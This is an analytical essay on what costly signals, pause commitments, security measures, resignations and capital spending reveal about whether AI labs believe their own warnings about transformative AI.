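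The brief caused trouble at OpenAI because Toner sat on its board. She and her coauthors had suggested that the launch of ChatGPT overshadowed OpenAI's efforts to signal caution. The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained to her that the paper was harmful at a time when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and that he tried to remove her from the board. Toner defended the paper as an academic study. The board dismissed Altman that November, he returned within days, and Toner then left the board.

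The quarrel suggests that a reputation for caution was valuable to an AI company in 2023. That makes the Claude delay somewhat weaker evidence, because a more valuable reputation gives a pretender more reason to bear the same cost.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic also provided the industry's best-known case of tied hands. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the company's ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy grouped these procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities each time effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) had grown fourfold, and to stop training a model if it came close to the next level before the safeguards were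 ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement addressed to the British government's proposals, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy.

The company left itself some ways to avoid the restrictions. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, as long as Anthropic published the change before acting on it. Anthropic could also imagine loosening the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

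A conditional promise like this is odd evidence of belief, because it costs least for a lab that never expects to have to keep it. Suppose that a pause would cost $10 billion and that the promise brings $1 billion in goodwill. A skeptical lab that sees a 5% chance of having to pause expects to lose $0.5 billion, which is less than the goodwill is worth, so it signs. A worried lab that sees a 50% chance expects to lose $5 billion. It may think a pause would be worth the cost if the danger were real, but it could pause then without having promised to, so on these figures it has less reason to sign than the skeptical lab.

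Anthropic's actual policy was somewhat better evidence than that, for two reasons. It tied the pause to tests of what Anthropic's models could do, so a lab that expected rapid progress would have expected to reach the thresholds even if it doubted the danger. Anthropic also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and a lab that fears an industry-wide disaster gains more from being copied than one that doesn't.

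Such a promise can cost a lab no more than withdrawing from it would. If the worried lab could abandon its pledge for $1 billion in lost trust, its expected loss from signing would fall from $5 billion to at most $0.5 billion. Since signing would earn $1 billion in goodwill, every lab would then sign, whatever it believed.

Anthropic loosened the policy several times before it dropped the pause. The second version, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to protect against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025)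 still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February, dropped that wording. In it, Anthropic separated its plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix describes when Anthropic would still delay. If it had a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it would wait for a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all its close competitors had strong safety measures, it would delay until it matched them. Both commitments are conditional, since Anthropic offers to bear a cost only if others bear it too or if it would keep its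 lead. The July 2026 version still has an appendix on competitors.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Governments had acted slowly, and a company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. The thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either.

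This kind of ambiguity weakens a tied-hands signal because the sender decides whether the condition that triggers its commitment has been met. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could trigger very expensive measures. Outsiders who saw no pause could not tell whether no model was dangerous or Anthropic had not declared one to be.

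### What reneging cost, and what it reveals

The policy was voluntary, so the penalty for abandoning the pause was mainly a loss of trust. Mowshowitz reports that nearly all mainstream coverage described the change as a retreat from core safety promises. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz concludes that people should give less weight to anything Anthropic calls a commitment in future. This could seriously hurt a company that may one day need competitors or governments to believe it.

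But even the critics did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had promised to. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. A tied-hands signal depends on an audience that will punish the sender for breaking a promise, and much of this audience either forgave Anthropic or had never believed it. Anthropic also withdrew the promise before any test result forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Eight months later it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the change evidently had not cut off its access to capital markets.

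If the penalty was as small as it looks, a lab that did not believe in the danger could have made the same promise in 2023 without expecting to lose much, so the promise was weak evidence that Anthropic believed in it. However, the strength of that evidence depends on the penalty Anthropic expected in 2023, which may have been larger than the one it later faced. Some employees seem to have taken the promise very seriously. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, predicted a substantial chance that its commitments would eventually force it to pause.

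Imitation has made such policies even less informative. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Since then, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Publishing a framework because the law requires it reveals nothing about a company's beliefs. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) points out that companies can send cheap signals without changing their behavior, while costly signals may prevent them from competing successfully.

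Anthropic did bear some costs under the old policy. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that block material useful for chemical and biological weapons, even though it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold. The safeguards are better evidence of concern than the promise was, because a lab that thought the danger imaginary would have had less reason to adopt them. But Anthropic says it implemented them "at reasonable costs", and a company that feared lawsuits or bad publicity might have accepted the same costs.

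Dropping the promise to pause is not good evidence that Anthropic had stopped believing its warnings. A lab that holds the superweapon view, expecting the first developer of advanced AI to dominate everyone else, has a strong reason to keep going while its competitors do. If such a lab would drop the promise with probability 0.7, and a lab that thinks AI resembles electricity would drop it with probability 0.6 for commercial reasons, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. An observer who gave the superweapon view a 30% chance would raise that to about 33%. An actual pause would have been far more informative. Williams and Freund argue that it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious.

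Patell and Guest find a related weakness in promises between governments. A promise reassures rivals only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than anything an aggressive government could hope to gain from a decisive advantage, and ordinary reputational damage is unlikely to be that large. Tied hands therefore restrain an actor least when it holds the superweapon view most firmly, because an actor that expects to win lasting power over everyone else has little reason to worry about angering them.

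### How observers respond

A signal that satisfies Spence's condition is useful only if observers take the cost into account. Quek tested this in December 2017 with four online experiments on a total of 1,707 American adults. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory, and that the cost attached to this threat was 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Each experiment described a different cost mechanism. In the tied-hands experiment, for example, X would incur the cost only if it failed to carry out the threat. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

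| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

High costs made threats more credible for three of the four mechanisms. The rise for the fourth, installment costs, was small enough to be chance (p = 0.147), perhaps because participants discounted payments that X had yet to make. A low cost helped only when it was reducible. For the other mechanisms, a threat with a cost of 2 was slightly less credible than a free one. These drops could also be chance, but they fit Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to send a stronger one. A lab that postpones a release by a week might likewise seem no more credible than one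 that doesn't postpone it.

The free threats were identical in substance, since none of them cost X anything, but their average scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the effect of a high cost for every mechanism except reducible costs. The description of a signal can evidently matter as much as its cost, which is a reason to distrust first impressions of a lab's carefully worded announcement.

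Quek found an even wider gap between theory and behavior in an earlier study (2016), in which participants played signaling games for real rewards. The costly signal cost 2 on the same scale, which in theory was enough to separate high-resolve senders from low-resolve ones completely. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. Receivers should then have taken costly threats more seriously, but they were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Free threats worked on 51% of receivers in an online version and 56% in a laboratory version at MIT.

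Observers' prior attitudes also affect how they respond to costly signals. Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals from Iran were most likely to change the minds of the people who least needed reassurance. More suspicious people tended to dismiss the signals, so the signals drove opinions further apart.

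Suppose a trusting observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is sincerely worried about its models, and a suspicious observer thinks the chance is 20%. The lab then delays a release. The trusting observer considers the delay four times as likely from a sincere lab as from an insincere one, and moves to 80%. The suspicious observer suspects a publicity stunt, considers the delay only 1.2 times as likely from a sincere lab, and moves to 23%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 57. Reactions to Anthropic's policy divided in a similar way. Some people made career decisions partly because they trusted Anthropic's assurances, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI labs, wrote that he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy.

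These experiments carry over only partly to beliefs about technology. The finding that prior attitudes shape responses probably carries over well, since people already disagree sharply about AI companies. Expertise may not help much. In a study by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018), which Quek cites, an elite political sample responded to costly signals much as the public did. The exact effect sizes are less likely to carry over, because Quek told his participants what each signal cost, whereas people outside an AI lab have to guess how much the lab lost by delaying a model. The lab also has an interest in making the figure sound large.

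The participants also judged whether a country would go to war, which everyone could later observe, whereas no later event will settle what a lab's leaders expected when they made a decision. Their task was also simpler because they knew the dispute was about territory. Yoder argues that states find it easier to signal resolve than to reassure others about their aims, partly because observers of a cooperative act often can't tell which issue motivated it. Someone watching a lab delay a release has the same difficulty, since the lab may be worried about a catastrophe, a lawsuit or an embarrassing product failure.

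## Indices: conduct that is hard to fake or makes sense only if the belief is true

A lab knows that people are watching when it delays a model or publishes a safety pledge, but observers also learn from conduct that nobody meant as a message or that an actor could hardly change. The political scientist Robert Jervis called such conduct an index in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo quote his definitions in their part of Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, a collection of tributes. A signal, such as a diplomatic protest, gets its meaning from an open or tacit understanding between the actors, whereas an index is evidence in itself because observers believe it to be "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions".

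Biologists similarly distinguish signals from cues. According to *Signaling* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a signal benefits the animal that sends it, while a cue is useful to others without the sender intending it. A wolf can tell from a deer's limp that the deer will be easy prey, but the deer does not limp to inform the wolf.

Indices overlap with costly signals. Jack Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), treats the two as the same idea and describes indices as "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". But they can inform observers for different reasons. A pretender could send a costly signal but decides it isn't worth it. With an index, the pretender either can't produce the conduct or hasn't thought to, because he doesn't know anyone is looking.

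An inference from an index to a belief is only as good as the observer's theory of how they are linked. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the example of social unrest in a rival country. Observers who think governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat the unrest as an index of aggression, while those who reject that theory will not. Observers of AI labs have the same problem. If they think a lab that expects a superweapon would guard its models as closely as warheads, they will take lax security as a sign that the lab doesn't expect one. If they think such a lab would put speed first, they will see lax security as consistent with that expectation.

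### When the actor learns what observers watch

Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices. In an interview titled *Does Instant Twitter Diplomacy Change The Game* (McAlvany, 2019), he described how the Allies misled Germany before D-Day. They spent a long time making certain sources credible, then used them to convince Hitler that the landing would come at Calais. The deception worked because the Germans thought they were learning something that the Allies wanted to hide.

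If analysts start to treat advertisements for counterintelligence staff as an index that a lab expects foreign spies, a lab that wants to seem important could advertise the jobs and never fill them. Rosenstock lists this as a general difficulty with signals from AI developers, since a signal can lose its meaning once people know what it is used for. She also compares natural byproducts of AI development with signals designed for the purpose. Byproducts take less work to establish, but relying on them greatly narrows the choice of what to look at.

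Some indices stay more reliable than others once a lab learns that observers use them. A lab can fake a job advertisement for almost nothing, but it can't pretend to cut its research computers off from the internet without losing most of the convenience of a connection. When a lab knows it is being watched, observers should treat its conduct as a signal and ask whether a lab that was only pretending to hold the belief would have made the same sacrifice.

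### Shelters and model weights

Some preparations pay off only if a particular event happens. Bomb shelters for civilians do little to help an army win, but they save lives if the country is attacked. General Carl Spaatz, a former chief of staff of the US Air Force, argued that Soviet shelter-building could be "one of the most significant indicators of its intentions", as Quek recounts. Thomas Schelling, the economist and Jervis's mentor, wrote in 1966 that civil defense could be very important in a crisis to a government that wanted a demonstration. Spaatz treated shelter-building as an index, while Schelling treated civil defense as a signal. President Kennedy used it as a signal during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when he announced plans for fallout shelters along with a request for more troops.

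Shelters are useful whichever side starts the war, so they are better evidence that a government thinks war is possible than that it intends to start one. American analysts argued about this in the 1970s, when some took the Soviet shelter program as proof that Moscow planned to fight and win a nuclear war. The CIA concluded in 1978 that the Soviet Union had shelters for its leaders and a minority of city dwellers, and that these would not embolden it to risk a nuclear attack.

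The closest equivalent in AI is the protection of model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. On the superweapon view, a hostile state would have an overwhelming reason to steal the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels. A lab reaches a level if it can probably stop the attackers listed for that level.

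| Level | Attackers a lab can probably stop | Attackers' approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

The security standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025 corresponds roughly to level 3. It covers criminal groups and corporate spies, but not the most sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model takes up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy it, which gives the lab time to notice. In February 2026, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that nobody could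 yet achieve level 5 and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

Level 3 security is weak evidence of the superweapon view. A company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would want to keep it from criminals and competitors even if it thought AI was an ordinary technology. OpenAI tightened its security partly for this kind of reason. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its technology to offline systems and restricted which employees could discuss which projects. OpenAI made these changes after accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs.

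Defenses needed only against a determined state, such as shielding rooms against electronic eavesdropping, would be more informative. Even these have some commercial justification, because a thief could spend $1 billion stealing a model that costs several billion dollars to train and still come out ahead. However, a stolen model loses much of its value once competitors surpass it.

Strong security also slows research, because researchers who need approval each time they access the weights run fewer experiments. A lab with the superweapon view can't easily accept that delay, since it has to weigh the risk that a rival state steals its model against the risk that a competitor builds a better one first. We should therefore expect partial security from many sincere believers as well as from a company protecting its property.

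Suppose a lab adopts a measure that slows its research by a tenth. The probability of doing this might be 0.4 for a lab with the superweapon view and 0.1 for a lab with the general-purpose view. (All figures in this section's examples are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 4, which would raise an observer's estimate that the lab holds the superweapon view from 30% to 63%. If a government customer demanded the same measure as a condition of a contract, the probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.4, and the estimate would rise only to 39%.

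### Private speech

Executives may be franker when they think no outsider is listening. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes an April 2026 New Yorker account of OpenAI's early years. In 2017 Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as its policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave the executives a presentation on how OpenAI might avert a "catastrophic" arms race, in which he suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO.

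The presentation shows that some people at OpenAI were discussing the strategic consequences of AI five years before ChatGPT. They had no chatbot to advertise, and the slides were not for the press. But the slides may still have been meant to influence colleagues. People write memos to win budgets, impress their superiors or defeat a rival plan, and a policy adviser has a professional reason to conclude that his employer faces a large policy problem. Alexander also describes a struggle at OpenAI between a faction around Amodei that stressed safety and one around Greg Brockman, the company's president, that stressed business. A presentation on arms races would have helped Amodei's side whether or not everyone on it believed every slide.

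Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Someone who expected a decisive weapon and wanted to get it first might well ask these questions, but so might the president of any startup. The recollection is also weaker evidence than the slides, because Hedley was describing a conversation from about nine years earlier and had since campaigned against OpenAI's plans to restructure itself as a business.

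Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accuses the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission, has produced documents from OpenAI's early years. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, emailed Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI's purpose included avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", and he objected that the structure then under discussion could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". These concerns come close to the superweapon view.

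The two men were negotiating with Musk over who would control the company, so they had a reason to make his control sound dangerous. But the argument could persuade only readers who took the premise seriously. The email is therefore fairly good evidence that the senders thought Musk and Altman found an AGI dictatorship conceivable, and somewhat weaker evidence of what the senders themselves expected.

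Brockman's diary notes from 2017, which also came out in the lawsuit, had a smaller audience than the email. In them, he asked himself what would get him to $1 billion. OpenAI has said that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes out of context. The notes make it harder to attribute everything Brockman did at OpenAI to fear of an AGI dictatorship, but they do not refute the email, because someone can have that fear and want to be rich at the same time.

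Litigation is especially useful as a source because a court can force a company to hand over papers it would rather keep private. But the public sees an unrepresentative selection of them, because each side files the passages that help its case. Musk's lawyers, for example, were looking for evidence that OpenAI's founders had deceived him, so they had little reason to file a routine memo comparing AI to electricity.

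Old documents are also stronger evidence than new ones. Suppose that in 2017 an executive who believed AGI would bring absolute power had a 0.5 probability of saying so in an email, and one who did not believe it had a 0.05 probability. The ratio is 10, so such an email would raise an observer's estimate that the executive believed it from 30% to 81%. By 2026, executives have seen their colleagues' emails in the newspapers. If a nonbeliever who wanted to look sincere to a future jury would now write the same sentence with probability 0.25, the ratio falls to 2 and the estimate rises only to 46%. Believers may also become more careful and discuss the subject by phone, which would weaken the evidence further.

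Witnesses in court know who is listening. Perjury laws give them a reason not to lie, but it is hard to prove that someone misreported what he expected nine years ago. Testimony is most useful when it can be checked against a document from the time, or when a witness admits something that hurts his own side.

Public statements are sometimes a better guide than private ones to what an actor will do. In the 2019 interview, Jervis considered a government that sounds reasonable in private and belligerent in public. He asked how it could carry out a reasonable agreement if it has to take a hard line to satisfy its people. Observers therefore sometimes treat the public message as better evidence of where relations can go. The same could be true of a lab whose chief privately doubts that AGI is near but has promised it to investors. The promise may be a better predictor of what the lab will build,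 though the private doubts are still better evidence of what the chief believes.

### Resignations and forfeited shares

A resignation is easier to connect to a belief than a company's costly act is, because the person who resigns makes the decision and bears the loss alone. A company spends its shareholders' money, and several people with different views usually have a say in the decision.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Alexander writes that the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. After journalists published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not cancel former employees' vested equity (shares they had already earned), so Kokotajlo seems to have kept his. The refusal is still good evidence, because he refused before OpenAI said this. If he thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would enforce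 the terms, he was giving up $1 million on average for the freedom to speak.

His refusal is weaker evidence of how strongly he held his beliefs. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, but someone who put it at 10% could have made the same choice, as could someone who thought it wrong to sign away the right to criticize. Kokotajlo later started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and his refusal gave him credibility there. He could hardly have counted on that benefit when he refused, but the next person to refuse will know about it and may be partly motivated by it.

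Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". Alexander says Coxon was "likely" giving up millions of dollars, but the loss would normally depend on how much of his equity had yet to vest, since employees who leave a private company usually keep their vested shares. Anthropic's registration statement for its share sale is dated the following month, but leaving shortly before the sale would not by itself have cost him those shares. Alexander was also writing to rebut people who call AI safety a corporate plot, so he had no reason to pick a low estimate.

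Neither resignation bears directly on the superweapon view. Both men warned that AI could escape human control and kill people, including those who built it. Someone can believe this without thinking that the first developer will gain power over everyone else. Their warnings do imply that they expect AI to become far more powerful than electricity or ordinary computing, which is evidence against the general-purpose view.

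Resignations are even harder to interpret as evidence of what a lab's staff believe, because those who resign are not a random sample of those who work there. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and ten resign in protest in a year. This could happen if 100 employees were deeply worried and a tenth of them left, or if 500 were deeply worried and one in 50 left. To tell which is true, an observer would need to know how likely a worried employee is to leave, which depends on mortgages, visas and unvested shares as well as on fear.

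Employees who expect a superweapon may have particular reasons to stay. Some will think their lab is the least bad candidate to build it, and others will want to be inside the winning company. Former employees also know one another, and one resignation may encourage the next, so an observer should not count each resignation as independent evidence.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

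Intelligence agencies draw such inferences professionally, but the leaders they advise often draw their own. In a chapter of Air University's *From the Mind to the Feet* (2011), Yarhi-Milo compared how civilian leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's intentions. She used more than 20,000 documents to study Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the American view of the Soviet Union during the Carter administration and Reagan's second term. In all three cases, the leaders relied mainly on the adversary's recent actions, while the agencies relied mainly on its military capabilities.

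Members of Carter's administration became more suspicious of the Soviet Union as it intervened in the developing world. Carter's own view began to change in 1978, when the Soviets intervened in the Horn of Africa, and changed decisively when they invaded Afghanistan. Under Reagan, opinions shifted because of Mikhail Gorbachev's treatment of dissidents, an arms control treaty and the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan. The Soviet nuclear buildup of the 1970s and Germany's rearmament led leaders to question those countries' intentions but gave them little evidence of what the intentions were. Intelligence agencies, meanwhile, assumed that Soviet and German plans would follow from the balance of forces. The American agencies did not state this assumption in their estimates or offer an alternative to it.

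Yarhi-Milo found that the agencies' assessments of intentions had at most a marginal effect on leaders, who thought they understood the adversary better. In her British case, however, cabinet opinion began to shift in December 1938, after intelligence reports of a possible German attack in Western Europe. Leaders may have been more inclined to ignore the agencies' judgments than the new information they reported.

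By 2013 Yarhi-Milo had extended the research to more than 30,000 documents and reached a less flattering view of the leaders. She now argued that they notice selectively, favoring behavior that fits their existing theories. They also give great weight to vivid impressions, above all from meeting the other side's leaders in person, even when the behavior behind those impressions is not a costly signal. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, for example, thought the Soviet retreat from Afghanistan showed only that the Soviets knew they could not win. Yarhi-Milo did not examine whether the leaders or the agencies were more often right, so her findings do not show which indicator is better.

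Similar habits would mislead observers of AI in predictable ways. An intelligence agency would count chips and data centers, which are better evidence of what a lab or a country could do than of what it expects. A minister would rely on his conversations with a lab's chief executive, who may be very persuasive in person. Both could easily neglect the rules on who may access model weights, because those rules are neither equipment to count nor a memorable encounter.

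## Spending: probability, stakes and whose money it is

Five American technology companies are on course to spend about $755 billion in 2026, much of it on AI. Many people take such spending as proof that the people who approve it believe transformative AI is coming, meaning, in the usual definition, AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That inference depends on three claims that are weaker than they look. The first is that nobody spends this much without expecting a matching return, the second is that only transformative AI could provide one, and the third is that the people who approve the spending must believe in it because their own companies are at stake.

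### What a bet reveals

An investor who pays C for a probability p of gaining G comes out ahead on average if p × G exceeds C. By investing, she reveals only that she thinks p is at least C/G. If she invests $100 billion, she must think p is at least 5% if the prize is worth $2 trillion, and at least 20% if it is worth $500 billion. An observer can't tell in either case whether she is just above the threshold or nearly certain.

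The more valuable someone thinks the prize is, the less confident they need to be of winning it to spend heavily. For example, someone who holds the superweapon view might value lasting power over everyone else at $50 trillion, and would then pay $100 billion for a 0.2% chance of it.

An investor's choices, like a government's, reflect what she wants as well as what she expects. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that if a person's choices among bets follow certain rules of consistency, an observer can deduce both how likely she thinks each outcome is and how much she values each prize. But this works only if a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. When it isn't, as with an umbrella that is worth more in the rain, economists call her utility state-dependent.

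Suppose an investor is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if AI transforms the economy and one that pays $25 if it doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she puts the probability of transformation at 20%, since 0.2 × 100 = 0.8 × 25. If AI would take her job and make each dollar twice as valuable to her, her indifference implies a probability of 11%. If AI would make her so rich that each dollar mattered half as much, it implies 33%. If AI would kill her, the $100 would be worthless to her, and no ticket could reveal what she expects.

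Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed in 1983 that an observer could separate a person's probabilities from her stakes by also learning what she would choose if someone told her the probabilities. But she can only answer that question hypothetically, so the observer is again relying on what she says instead of what she spends.

Share prices have the same problem, because a price depends both on how likely each outcome is and on how much investors would value money if it happened (*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, 2026). *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) argues that investors who fear that AI will displace them buy AI shares as partial insurance, which pushes AI companies' valuations above those of comparable companies. High share prices may therefore exaggerate how much AI growth investors expect.

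### What ordinary demand can explain

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles the five companies' capital expenditure, their spending on buildings and equipment, in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
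| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

Most of the 2026 figures are the companies' own forecasts. The 2027 figures are Wachter and Wachter's estimates, because no company had given formal guidance for that year. The totals include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

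Wachter and Wachter infer managers' beliefs from the spending. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so $155 billion of annual spending in 2022 would have maintained a stock worth about $620 billion. In their model, companies want equipment in proportion to how productive it is. The $2.45 trillion that the five companies will spend from 2024 to 2027 is enough to replace what wears out and multiply the stock by about 2.7. Managers are therefore behaving as if AI had made their sector about 2.7 times as productive.

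That is a large jump, but it alone adds only about 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. The higher-growth scenarios, which reach 58 points, depend on further jumps. Wachter and Wachter give these a 50% chance in each of two years. They base that probability partly on industry forecasts and do not derive it from the spending. They calculate that the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei predicts would take about three more jumps of the same size. The spending is well below what that prediction would justify, although shortages of chips and electricity may also be limiting it.

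The returns the companies need are also within the range of an ordinary, if very large, industry. If investors want a 15% return each year and the equipment loses 25% of its value each year, each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year after running costs. The $755 billion spent in 2026 would therefore have to earn about $300 billion in its first full year. That is roughly 1% of American GDP, and the customers are all over the world.

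If each dollar of spending has to earn 40 cents a year, Oracle's $65 billion has to earn $26 billion a year. Oracle has told investors to expect sales of $90 billion in its 2027 fiscal year, up from $67 billion the year before. The extra $23 billion falls slightly short, even before running costs, so Oracle must be counting on further growth. But it could expect that growth to come from businesses that want to rent computers, without expecting a superintelligence.

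The economist Basil Halperin made a similar point in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March. He noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in a year, and thought AI companies could keep growing very fast, in something like the boom of the late 1990s, without a new industrial revolution in the next five years.

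Wachter and Wachter's estimate for Amazon rests partly on large commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use the company's chips, and both labs pay their bills partly with investors' money. An observer who treats the labs' fundraising and Amazon's construction as separate evidence of belief may therefore be counting the same investors' belief twice.

The spending is still strong evidence against the belief that AI will hardly matter. A company that believed this would have little reason to increase its capital expenditure fivefold or more, as Alphabet and Microsoft are doing. But the spending barely distinguishes the superweapon view from the general-purpose view. If a company would spend this much with probability 0.95 under the superweapon view and 0.8 under the general-purpose view, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and an observer who gave the superweapon view a 30% chance would move to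 34%. In Spence's terms, the cost does not separate the two views, because a company with the general-purpose view also expects to earn its money back.

### The fear of spending too little

Several executives have justified the spending by pointing to the risk of holding back. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He added that the company could find other uses for any surplus equipment. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate for Meta, but he saw more risk in being too slow.

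A company may spend on AI as insurance. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, because a fire would cost them far more than the premium. Let p be the probability that AI takes off, C the amount spent, G the company's gain if AI takes off, and L the value of the existing business it would lose if AI took off without it. Spending makes sense if p exceeds C/(G + L). For a company with $500 billion to gain and $1.5 trillion to lose, spending $100 billion makes sense if p is above 5%, the same threshold as for a company with $2 trillion to gain and nothing to lose. Alphabet has a very profitable search business to defend, so it has reason to spend heavily even on a possibility it considers unlikely.

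If surplus equipment keeps some of its value, the threshold falls again. If Alphabet could recover $60 billion of the $100 billion by repurposing the equipment, it would risk only $40 billion, and the threshold would be 2%.

Competition also inflates total spending. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 analysis by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz of research races in which the winner takes the whole market. If five companies each think they have a 40% chance of winning a market worth $1 trillion, each can justify spending $400 billion. Together they spend $2 trillion, twice what the market is worth. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeated their calculation for each company separately. The implied jump in productivity ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the result does not depend only on adding up rivals' spending.

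Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* objects that the method assumes the companies' expectations are accurate. This assumption is a problem for forecasting GDP, but less of a problem for inferring what managers believe, since managers in a bubble can still be sincere.

### Whose money is at stake

The C in the threshold should be what the decision-maker stands to lose, which may be much less than the price of the data center. Suppose a startup builds a $100 billion data center with $20 billion from its shareholders and $80 billion of debt. If the project fails, the startup defaults and the shareholders lose their $20 billion. If the project succeeds, it is worth $500 billion, and the shareholders keep $420 billion after repaying the loan (ignoring interest). They will therefore go ahead if they think the probability of success is just under 5%, whereas they would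 have needed 20% if they had put up the full $100 billion themselves.

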